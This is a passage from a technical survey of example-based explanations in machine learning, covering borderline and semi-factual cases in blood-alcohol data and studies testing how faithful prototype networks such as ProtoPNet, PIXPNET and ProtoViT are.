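The early evidence that people prefer borderline cases is limited. Cummins and Bridge report that in the experiment by Doyle and colleagues, one expert preferred the borderline case to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. The exception was when the nearest neighbour was identical to the input. Random choices would favour the borderline case this often with a probability of only about 2%, so the expert probably had a real preference, but the result doesn't show whether other people share it.

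### Rules for finding borderline cases

Doyle and colleagues needed an expert's help to find these cases. For each feature and class, the expert draws a curve showing how useful an example would be, depending on how it differs from the input on that feature. Five features and two classes therefore require ten curves. When the prediction is "over", the curve for units of alcohol is high for examples with fewer units than the input and low for those with more. It also falls off when the difference is very large. The method takes a weighted average of these values over the features and shows the example of the predicted class with the highest average.

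Cummins and Bridge wanted to avoid the curves. Their method, KLEOR, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest example with a different class from the one predicted. The boundary must lie somewhere between the input and this example, so a borderline case of the predicted class should lie there too. They propose three rules:

- Sim-Miss picks the example of the predicted class that is closest to the nearest unlike neighbour.
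- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only examples that are closer to the input than the nearest unlike neighbour is.
- Attr-Sim makes that comparison feature by feature. It looks for examples that pass on as many features as possible, and among those picks the one closest to the nearest unlike neighbour.

Suppose units of alcohol are the only feature, the input is 3, and the prediction is "under". The nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest drinker over the limit, had 6 units. Drinkers with 2.8, 4.5 and 6.3 units were under. Sim-Miss picks 6.3 because it is only 0.3 from the nearest unlike neighbour, but this drinker is on the far side of that neighbour from the input and may be an error in the data. Global-Sim excludes 6.3 because it is farther from the input (3.3) than the nearest unlike neighbour is (3), and picks 4.5.

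Cummins and Bridge say that Attr-Sim's condition puts an example's value for a numerical feature between the input's value and the nearest unlike neighbour's. Their formula is less strict, because it compares only distances from the input. A drinker with 1 unit would also pass, because the difference from the input is 2 units, even though this drinker is on the opposite side of the input from the nearest unlike neighbour. The preference for examples close to the nearest unlike neighbour makes such a choice less likely but doesn't rule it out.

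The nearest unlike neighbour can be in the wrong place. When three neighbours vote, two drinkers under the limit can outvote one over it, even if the one over the limit lies between the input and the closest drinker under the limit. Searching between the input and the outvoted drinker would lead away from the boundary. Cummins and Bridge therefore skip any unlike neighbour that is at least as close to the input's nearest same-class neighbour as the input is.

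They tested the rules on data from 127 people they had met in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. A breathalyser had determined each person's class. They split the data at random 100 times, each time using 85 people as stored examples and 42 as inputs. When a rule found no suitable example, it returned the nearest neighbour in the predicted class. They then showed pairs of explanations to staff and students of their department and asked which was more convincing. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005), an earlier account of the same experiment, separates the respondents who had already heard a presentation of the idea from those who had not.

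| Rule | Fell back on the nearest neighbour | Preferred to the expert-curve method, all 30 sets of answers | The same, 14 people new to the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | 20% | 27 to 2 | 13 to 1 |
| Global-Sim | 41% | 21 to 6 | 8 to 4 |
| Attr-Sim | 24% | 22 to 6 | 10 to 4 |

The people who knew nothing about the idea had similar preferences, so familiarity doesn't explain the result. But some of them answered again after hearing about it, so the 30 sets of answers came from fewer than 30 people. The experiment shows which borderline cases people prefer, but it doesn't test the original claim that they prefer borderline cases to close ones. All four methods are designed to find borderline cases, and the researchers left out every explanation in which a method had fallen back on the nearest neighbour. Every prediction in the test was also correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether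 a convincing example would persuade people of a wrong answer.

A later study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh (2006) did test the original claim. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* that the participants favoured borderline cases for decisions about bronchiolitis, but not for blood alcohol or for a third task, an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues suspected that the effects of the features were less obvious in bronchiolitis. That would make sense, because people know what an extra drink does, so a borderline case adds little to what they can work out from a close one.

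### A local model, and examples that begin with "even if"

The expert's curves give the direction in which each feature shifts the prediction. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) estimate this direction from the data with logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. They fit it only to cases around the input, so a positive weight for alcohol means that, for people like this one, more alcohol makes "over" more likely.

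The same model can be used to choose the example. Suppose the probability of being over the limit, near the input, is 1 / (1 + e^(5 − units)). A person who drank 3 units has a probability of 0.12. Three candidates under the limit drank 2, 4 and 4.8 units and have probabilities of 0.05, 0.27 and 0.45. The method shows the person who drank 4.8 units, because their probability is closest to 0.5.

In *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) report that users were more satisfied with this local method's explanations than with ordinary nearest neighbours, and more confident in them. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. Rudin's objection to imitations also applies, because the local model imitates the classifier around the input and may have a different boundary. A case near one boundary may therefore be far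 from the other.

Aryal and Keane call such examples semi-factuals. A semi-factual differs noticeably from the input but has the same class, as in "even if you doubled your income, you would still be refused the loan". A counterfactual has a different class from the input, as in "if you asked for a shorter loan, you would get it".

Psychologists have found that counterfactuals and semi-factuals have opposite effects on how people think about causes. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne about a man called Philip who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who read that he would have been fine if he had chosen something else judged his choice to be more of a cause. Those who read that he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split judged his choice to be less of a cause. Semi-factuals make an outcome seem inevitable and discourage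 people from questioning it.

This is awkward for the drink-driving argument, which works only because alcohol affects the result. Someone who reads "even if you had drunk 4.5 units, you would still have been under the limit" may accept the prediction but also come to believe that the number of drinks matters less than it does. Aryal and Keane warn that people could misuse such explanations, and want future systems to check that the unchanged outcome is robust and doesn't depend on hidden interactions with other features.

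They also compared five ways of finding semi-factuals on seven datasets of tabular records, covering income, blood alcohol, diabetes and several kinds of credit decision. Every record served once as the input. The methods were the three KLEOR rules, the local model, and a new one called Most Distant Neighbours. For each feature, the new method looks separately at same-class examples with higher and with lower values than the input, and gives each example the score

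(features equal to the input's / all features) + (difference on the chosen feature / largest difference in that direction)

It then shows the example with the highest score over all the features. It ranked first on three of six measures: distance from the input, the share of other examples that are closer to the input, and that score. The local model was a close second. The KLEOR rules found examples closer to the nearest unlike neighbour.

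These rankings follow largely from how each method works. KLEOR selects examples near the nearest unlike neighbour, and Most Distant Neighbours selects them by a score that is also one of the six measures. That score does not measure what makes a borderline case convincing. For example, two people who were under the limit might match the man with 3 units on the other four features, one having drunk nothing and the other 4.5 units, the lowest and highest values in the class. Both would score 4/5 + 1 = 1.8, although the person who drank nothing gives no reason to think that 3 units is safe.

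On three of the datasets, every example the new method found differed from the input in several features, which makes an "even if" sentence hard to write. Aryal and Keane call the shortage of user studies a severe limitation, and their measures cannot show which of the five methods helps people.

### What the argument needs from the features

An a fortiori argument requires knowing whether increasing each feature makes a class more or less likely. Nugent and colleagues recommend their approach for fields where nobody understands the causes in detail but experts can still state the direction of the effects. Alcohol, body weight and temperature are features of this kind, but most entries in a network's feature vector are not. Entry 87 may respond to a striped wing in one photograph and to a fence in another, so nobody can say in advance whether a higher value makes the class "sparrow" more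 likely.

A program can still find borderline examples in feature space. The output layer is linear, so any training image of the predicted class with a smaller margin than the input is closer to the boundary in terms of scores. But a person looking at that image may not see why it is closer. Someone who reads "4.5 units" sees at once that the example is more extreme than the input and in which respect. A sparrow with a small margin might be blurred, half hidden by leaves, or an unusual colour. Unless people can see that it is less sparrow-like than the input in a respect that matters to the network, they may just think it a poor example, and they have no reason to conclude that the input must be a sparrow too.

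Borderline images are also more likely to be errors. Aryal and Keane note that Doyle and colleagues often valued examples less the closer the examples were to the boundary, because those near it were more likely to be outliers in their class.

For images, a generated sequence can partly replace the missing direction. Aryal and Keane describe PIECE, a method by Kenny and Keane (2021) that finds an input's exceptional features and changes them step by step to values that are normal for another class. A generative network draws the result, and the last image before the class changes is the semi-factual. If a handwritten 7 bends gradually towards a 9 and is still classified as a 7, a viewer can see the direction and make the a fortiori inference. But the viewer must trust the generative network to draw the classifier's features accurately, and the example is no longer a real one.

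### Adding the nearest unlike neighbour

A display can also show an example from the other side of the boundary. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, consider an 80 kg man who drank 6 units in one hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. Their best example of a neighbour from the other class is a man who matches him in everything except that he drank over an hour and a half, and he was under the limit. This suggests that the time mattered, and that the first man could have stayed under the limit by drinking more slowly. In their bad example, a woman drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal and was under the limit. She differs from the man in four respects, so a reader can't tell which of them mattered.

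In one study, an unlike neighbour counted as good if it differed from the input in at most two features. In nearly all of the study's 20 commonly used datasets, good pairs made up less than 1% of all pairs of examples with different classes. In the blood-alcohol data, they made up 1.5%. Allowing small differences in numerical values, such as 1%, didn't raise these percentages much.

Those percentages may overstate the shortage for an individual input, which needs only one good counterfactual. The blood-alcohol data contain 9,291 people and about 19 million pairs with different classes, so each person belongs to roughly 4,000 such pairs. If 1.5% of those pairs are good, a person has about 60 good counterfactuals on average, though some people may have none. The shortage is more serious in most of the other datasets, where the share rounds to zero.

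Gates and colleagues tested how people react to a nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest example of the other class. They recruited 110 people, mostly young and with a scientific or technical background, and analysed the answers of the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. In each trial, a system predicted whether a drinker was over the limit and explained the prediction by showing the nearest neighbour alone, the nearest neighbour with a table of similarities and differences, the nearest neighbour with the same comparison as text, or the nearest neighbour with the nearest unlike neighbour. The participants rated how well the explanation helped them assess the decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future, each on a five-point scale.

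The unlike neighbour made explanations about 0.3 points less convincing than the nearest neighbour alone and reduced trust by a similar amount, although the researchers had expected it to help people see how far the prediction's support extended. It also lowered ratings of how well the explanations helped people assess decisions, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the neighbour was to the input. The table and the text made no significant difference compared with the nearest neighbour alone.

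Lower trust may be reasonable here, because about half of the 12 predictions were wrong and the participants didn't know which. A person who saw two similar drinkers, one over the limit and one under, had a good reason to doubt the system. Ideally, the unlike neighbour would reduce trust more for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but the ratings that Gates and colleagues report are averages over both, so they don't show whether it did. They cite an encouraging result from the 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues, in which unlike neighbours had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect. Gates and colleagues also suggest that experts in a more complex field might make better use of unlike neighbours.

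### Prototypes placed near the boundary on purpose

A prototype network can learn both kinds of example. ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes prototypes away from the other classes, so they tend to represent features that are easy to tell apart. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) describes ST-ProtoPNet, a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues. They call these prototypes trivial and add a second set, called support prototypes. Training alternates between the two sets, pushing the trivial prototypes of different classes far apart and keeping the support prototypes close to the boundary between classes. The final classification combines an input's similarities to both sets.

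The name comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Only the training examples closest to that boundary, the support vectors, determine where it goes.

If the prototypes in the two-class example move closer to the boundary, from (0,0) and (4,0) to (1.5,0) and (2.5,0), the boundary stays at x = 2 and every input keeps its class. But the point (1,0) now has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 to the prototypes, and its probability of A drops from 0.9997 to 0.88. The point (0,0), the most typical member of class A in the original layout, is now 1.5 away from its nearest prototype.

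In an example that Narayanan and Bergen describe, the trivial prototypes tended to focus on the most obvious differences between classes, such as backgrounds, while the support prototypes focused on the objects themselves. This is plausible, because if two species of seabird both appear over water, the water can't separate them, and a prototype that has to work near their boundary must rely on the birds. The support prototypes would therefore be more useful for learning how the network tells similar species apart, and the trivial ones for checking whether it relies on backgrounds. ST-ProtoPNet learns equal numbers of both kinds, and the same total for every class, which Narayanan and Bergen consider a drawback when classes differ in size.

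Both sets contribute to the class scores, so both belong to a built-in explanation. Closeness to the boundary is a drawback when training projects prototypes onto real patches, because Chen and colleagues' projection theorem gives no guarantee for an image with a small margin.

### Which prototypes a classifier could do without

Kerem and Weiss (2023), in *On Error and Compression Rates for Prototype Rules*, prove that a nearest-prototype classifier doesn't need its typical examples. Each prototype has a cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other prototype. Two prototypes are neighbours if their cells share a wall. With Euclidean distance, one can simultaneously delete every prototype whose neighbours all have its own class, and almost every possible input will keep its predicted class.

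Suppose the prototypes lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 4 and 5. The prototypes at 0 and 1 have only A neighbours, and the one at 5 has only a B neighbour. Deleting these three leaves 2 and 4, so the boundary stays at 3, halfway between them.

This works in any number of dimensions, for the following reason. Suppose that an input x belonged to class A before the deletion, and that its closest remaining prototype, q, has a different class. The straight line from x to q starts in the region of class A and ends outside it, so at some point y it passes from the cell of an A prototype, a, into a cell of another class. Since a has a neighbour of another class, it was not deleted. No prototype is closer to y than a, so the path from x to a through y is no longer than the line from x to q. The direct distance from x to a is therefore shorter than the distance from x to q,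 unless a and q are the same point, which is impossible because they have different classes. This contradicts the assumption that q is the closest remaining prototype to x. The exceptions allowed by "almost every" are inputs in special positions, such as those exactly on a boundary.

Kerem and Weiss note that the result can fail with other distances. It also applies only when a single nearest prototype decides the class. In a vote among several neighbours, or in a sum of similarities like ProtoPNet's, a deleted prototype may have contributed to the classification.

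They describe the remaining prototypes as a blanket around the decision boundary. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so covering it takes fewer points than covering the whole region of each class. For n training examples in three dimensions, with a smooth boundary and some further assumptions, the number of prototypes grows roughly as n^0.6 before deletion and n^0.4 after it. In a test on about 19,000 images of the letters A to J in different fonts, deletion greatly reduced the number of prototypes without changing the error rates.

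Kerem and Weiss first reduced each image to three numbers to make the computation manageable. Finding all the neighbouring cells exactly can become impractical as the number of dimensions grows, and a typical feature space has hundreds. For such cases, they propose treating two prototypes as neighbours only if some training example has one as its closest prototype and the other as its second closest. This shortcut can miss some neighbours, so using it to decide which prototypes to delete may change some predictions.

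Typical examples and boundary examples therefore serve different purposes. A typical 7 shows what the classifier's 7s look like, but a nearest-prototype classifier may not need it to classify inputs. The odd 7s next to the 1s and 9s, like those that Hart's algorithm collects, determine where the class ends. Deletion also changes which example a person sees for an input whose class stays the same. On the line above, the input 0 originally coincided with a prototype, but after the deletion its closest prototype is 2 away. If the prototypes serve as the data for the trust score, this input's score falls from infinity to 2, although the decision boundary has not moved.

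## Experiments in which the network's similarity differs from human similarity

A reader can check the records to see why two drinkers count as similar, but has to judge the resemblance between photographs by eye. *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, therefore says that ProtoPNet should treat two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. The researchers reason that pointing out a resemblance explains a judgement only to someone who finds the two things similar for the same reasons. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the feature vectors, which nobody can do.

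The network's similarity can differ from human similarity in two ways. The network may give a high score to patches that don't look alike, in which case the matches in an explanation may mislead. It may also give a low score to patches that do look alike, and then a person can't predict how it will treat a new photograph that resembles an old one. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment for each case.

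### A head prototype that matches a stomach

To produce a high score without a resemblance, they started from photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly. They picked a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head, and chose a different place, such as the stomach. Then they adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to increase

(average similarity to the prototype at the new place) − (average similarity at the original place)

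No pixel value could change by more than 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and too little for a person to see. In examples for three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19), the best match for the prototype moved to a place that made no sense, while the predicted species stayed correct. In one example, the stomach scored higher after the change than the head had before it.

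The prediction could stay the same because ProtoPNet's class scores don't depend on where in the photograph a prototype's match is located. A correct prediction is therefore no evidence that the match makes sense.

Most of the evidence consists of selected examples, but Hoffmann and colleagues also give a count for two backbones. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move the five most similar prototypes to other patches. They counted the photograph as a success if at least one of the five ended up more similar to another patch than to its original one. They then repeated the test after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

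| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success in moving a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The 99.5% figure counts a photograph even if only one prototype out of five matches a new patch, and that patch may lie right next to the old one. It therefore doesn't show that a head prototype would match a stomach that often. Adversarial training helps, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 points and still leaves roughly three photographs in ten open to the attack.

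Small changes of this kind fool most image classifiers, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find this very surprising. The result proves that ProtoPNet can give a high similarity to patches that look nothing alike, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in unaltered photographs.

### Compression that people hardly notice

The experiment in the other direction needs no attacker, only JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail and leaves faint traces in the image. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all their training images to 20% quality, and left the other species' images alone. After training, they recorded the most similar prototype for each compressed test photograph of the 100 species. They then gave the network the uncompressed original, which looks almost the same.

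In their examples, the similarity to that prototype fell sharply. The prototypes with the highest similarities also often differed between the compressed photograph and the original. Someone comparing the two explanations would see different reasons for what looks like the same picture.

These are selected examples too, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set:

| Backbone | Test images compressed as in training | Uncompressed test images |
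|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Because the images of the other 100 species are identical in both columns, the whole drop in accuracy comes from the species with compressed training images. Those species make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 points.

The compression traces were useful for classification because they indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. The similarity scores were faithful in the sense that they changed because the decision depended on the compression. But a person who sees a bird's head beside a similar head will think of the colour or the bill, and nothing in the display indicates that compression affected the score.

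To fix this, the researchers compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression traces no longer carried information about the class. The similarities became steadier, although some erratic changes remained. Accuracy on uncompressed images was 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% for the three backbones, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for ordinarily trained ProtoPNets. Accuracy therefore fell by at most about two points, far less than with adversarial training.

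However, this remedy works only for differences that someone has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues mention lighting, zoom and the recording device as other sources of noise, and they worry most about medical images. Most people would notice if a stomach were matched to a head, but few could spot an equally absurd match in a scan. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

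### What a similarity score can depend on

Even when two highlighted patches look alike, their similarity score may come from pixels outside them. ProtoPNet draws its boxes as if each feature vector in its grid described only the corresponding cell of the photograph.

The receptive field of a number inside a network is the set of input pixels that can affect it. If a layer computes each output from a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide. A second layer of the same kind combines 3 by 3 outputs of the first, which widens the field to 5 pixels. When a layer halves the resolution, every later layer adds twice as many pixels to the width as before. After dozens of layers, the field can cover the entire photograph. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that it does so in most of the backbones used for ProtoPNet and its successors. The smallest average they found was about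 70% of the image, for VGG19. A box around 5% of the pixels can therefore leave out most of the pixels that could have affected the score.

Enlarging the grid of similarities adds a second problem. It turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixel values, and the smooth result looks as if each pixel had been measured separately. It also assumes that the top right vector describes the top right of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that if a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid internally, every class score would stay the same, but a match in the top right corner would produce a box in the bottom left. Real backbones don't do this, but the example shows that the enlargement ignores how the network is built.

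Their own network, PIXPNET, instead calculates the exact receptive field of each feature vector and colours that whole region according to the vector's similarity, using the highest value where regions overlap. It can also take its features from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller.

To compare the maps, Carmichael and colleagues began with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones in the order of importance given by each map. The better the map, the fewer pixels it should take to recover the original similarity. The table shows results for four versions of PIXPNET on uncropped bird photographs.

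| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PIXPNET's map | Pixels needed, enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The corrected map is better in every row. Smaller receptive fields make the explanation more specific but lower accuracy, by about five points between the last row and the first. Carmichael and colleagues describe PIXPNET as the only network of its kind that truly ties prototypes to parts of an image. That description doesn't fit their most accurate version, which reached 81.8% accuracy with a receptive field of 100%.

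### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a score, but a few of them may have nearly all the influence. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) looked for the pixels that influence the score in practice. They studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which uses similarities to prototypes to send an image down a decision tree.

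For each match, they ranked the pixels by importance and coloured the top 0.1% black, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 2%. After each step they divided the new similarity by the original one, and they averaged these ratios. A low average means that the top-ranked pixels mattered to the similarity, while an average near 1 means that they made little or no difference.

They compared the enlarged grid with prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels, much as PCX divides a class score among neurons. The baseline was a random ranking. All four networks had a ResNet50 backbone. In each cell below, the first number is for the prototype pictures and the second is for the matching patches in test images.

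| Network and images | Enlarged grid | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

The enlarged grid was barely better than chance for ProtoTree but much better for ProtoPNet, where it came fairly close to PRP on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues think this is because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, which makes it hard to miss. A third method, SmoothGrads, which averages each pixel's effect over several noisy copies of the image, also beat the enlarged grid in every comparison.

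Black pixels are unnatural, so part of each drop in similarity comes from damage to the picture. Random deletion alone lowered the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes by 23% on birds and 40% on cars. The researchers limited deletion to 2% in this test to reduce this effect.

In a test that deleted up to 10% of the image, starting with the pixels PRP ranked highest, the average similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% was gone. That is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one grid cell. For ProtoTree's prototypes, and those of a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, similarity fell that far after about 7% was deleted. A receptive field can therefore cover the whole photograph without every part mattering equally. Although the enlarged grid is often the wrong map to use, a good map can still narrow down the source of a score.

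An inaccurate map can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a picture as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With the enlarged grid, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its test patches seemed to show background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. Someone who trusted the enlarged-grid pictures would conclude that ProtoTree recognises many birds by the branches they sit on. The choice of map mattered much less for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, where 2.1% of prototypes seemed to show background with the enlarged grid and 1.4% with PRP.

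Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work showing the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's pictures hid its reliance on irrelevant marks, such as watermarks. They point out that even a correct location doesn't show whether the network's similarity matches human similarity, because the network can use the image region containing the bird and still compare properties that no person would recognise.

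### Changing only what lies outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the prototype with the highest similarity to each test photograph of a bird and drew a box around the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map. They then used an optimiser to lower that similarity by altering only the pixels outside the box. If the similarity depended only on the pixels inside the box, the optimiser would be unable to lower it.

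They measured how much the similarity fell, how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, how much accuracy changed, and how far the box moved. The measure of movement is

1 − (area shared by the old and new boxes / total area that the two boxes cover)

which is 0 if the box stays put and 1 if the two boxes don't overlap. A box that shifts sideways by half its width scores 2/3.

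In one example, the similarity fell by 75% although the pixels in the box had not changed. Of the four networks that Sacha and colleagues compared, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except movement of the box. TesNet was the least vulnerable. It projects feature vectors onto its prototypes instead of measuring their distance from them. TesNet remained about as stable when the researchers removed two special terms from its loss, so they suspect that its stability comes from its similarity function. ProtoPNet and TesNet also did better with a VGG16 backbone, probably because its receptive fields are narrower.

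To reduce the problem, the researchers passed each training image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. This penalty, combined with random masking of the training images, made all four networks more stable, but the second pass added about 40% to the training time.

Like the head-on-stomach experiment, this benchmark searches for the most damaging change. The background of an ordinary photograph may have little influence on the score, even though an optimiser can design a background that lowers it.

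Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested classifiers built on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute each patch's feature vector using information from all the others. Instead of using an optimiser, they passed each highlighted region by itself through the trained network, so that the rest of the image could not affect its features. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 40 points for a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone, by 48 for a related network called ProtoPFormer, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which was then hardly better than guessing.

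Some of this loss must come from the networks never having seen isolated fragments. The researchers therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In another test, they painted over a highlighted part with the image's average colour. Existing networks still assigned the part 75–95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

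The most direct solution is to separate the parts before the backbone mixes them. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses masks to cut an image into several views, so that a prototype's similarity can depend only on a small patch. Tomczyk and colleagues pass each part through the backbone alone and combine information from two parts only in a separate term, which the explanation attributes to that pair. Their explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for other networks. These designs identify which pixels produced a score, but a person may still see a different resemblance in those pixels from the one the network measured.

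### Bird species explained by parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a network needs prototypes that resemble its inputs. They trained ProtoViT on the 200 bird species with three backbones. Then they searched photographs of cars for the patches whose feature vectors were most similar to the bird prototypes, replaced the prototypes with these, and trained the network further. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 other bird species.

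They also tried a simpler method, which used car photographs in the projection stage of ordinary training. ProtoViT's projection requires each prototype to come from an image of its own class, so they assigned the cars to bird species at random. The table shows accuracy on the original bird photographs, averaged over five runs.

| Source of prototypes | CaiT | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
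| The 200 bird species | 87.2% | 86.1% | 84.5% |
| Other bird species, closest matches | 85.6% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Cars, closest matches | 85.7% | 83.6% | 77.8% |
| Cars, projection in ordinary training | 74.5% | 77.1% | 68.6% |

Car prototypes chosen as the closest matches lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with the CaiT backbone, 2.5 with DeiT-Small and 6.7 with DeiT-Tiny. Prototypes from other birds were hardly better than car prototypes for the two larger backbones. The method of choosing car patches mattered much more, since the simpler method lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average.

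A plausible explanation is that prototypes act as reference points in feature space, and the class scores depend on the input's similarity to many of them together. Distances to these points can locate an input even if it looks nothing like the prototypes. In the earlier two-class example, the prototypes could move up by 50 without changing any prediction. ProtoViT has about 2,000 prototypes, and its output layer can learn new weights for them. Baniecki and Biecek found that accuracy fell as they replaced more prototypes, and that refitting this layer affected how much it fell.

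The resulting explanations look absurd. The prototype that contributed most to classifying a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, was a car's headlight, which matched the bird's eye with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches paired a black wing with a black car door, and blue feathers with blue paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into such pairs, because people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. They conclude that prototype networks are not inherently interpretable and deserve no more trust than other networks in high-stakes decisions.

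The experiment shows that a network can classify birds well while its explanations show cars, so high accuracy doesn't establish that the prototypes are meaningful. But the researchers deliberately replaced the prototypes with the closest substitutes they could find, then trained the network to work with them, so the result doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless. An ordinary prototype comes from a training photograph of its own class, and its similarity to the input may still reflect something a person can see, such as a red crown. Testing this would require changing the crown and measuring the score, which this experiment did not do.

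A person who looks at the prototypes will notice the cars. But Baniecki and Biecek also found that a prototype network can be manipulated so that a trigger in the image changes its prediction but stays hidden in its explanation.

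## Later prototype networks and how their prototypes are measured

Compressing a photograph can sharply lower ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and several of its ten prototypes for a species can show the same wing. Researchers designed later networks to correct such faults, and they also needed ways to measure whether the prototypes had improved. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a network can classify birds well with prototypes taken from pictures of cars.

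### Sharing prototypes and making them steadier

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, so 200 bird species need 2,000 of them even though many species have similar wings. ProtoPool (2022) lets classes share prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain that each class has several slots and training decides which prototype fills each one. In their experiments, ProtoPool used 205 prototypes for all 200 species. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole photograph from its highest similarity. As a result, a prototype that matches blue sky equally well everywhere contributes almost nothing, while one that matches a single patch keeps most of its score.

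PIP-Net (2023) is designed to bring prototypes closer to the real parts of objects, and its training also addresses the instability that Hoffmann and colleagues found with JPEG compression. The backbone produces a list of numbers for each cell of its grid, and each position in that list serves as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. The version that Schlinge and colleagues tested has 2,048 prototypes. A softmax turns a cell's numbers into shares that add up to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to one prototype. A prototype's score for the photograph is its highest share in any cell.

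During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same patch, for example with different brightness. The alignment loss is low when both versions activate the same prototype. On its own, this loss could be minimised by assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype. The tanh loss prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images. The backbone first trains with only these two losses, which need no class labels. The whole network then trains with both losses and an ordinary classification loss. As with random compression, this prepares the network only for the kinds of alteration included in training.

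PIP-Net's output layer has no negative weights, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. To keep the number of nonzero weights small, training replaces a class's total t with log(t² + 1). Raising t from 10 to 11 then adds only 0.19 to the score, while lowering a rival class's total from 1 to 0 subtracts 0.69 from that class's score. Training therefore favours removing a rival's last weights over adding to weights that are already large. On the birds, 858 of the 2,048 prototypes kept a weight for at least one species, and 99.3% of all weights were zero. That leaves about 14 nonzero weights per species, if the percentage covers all 2,048 prototypes.

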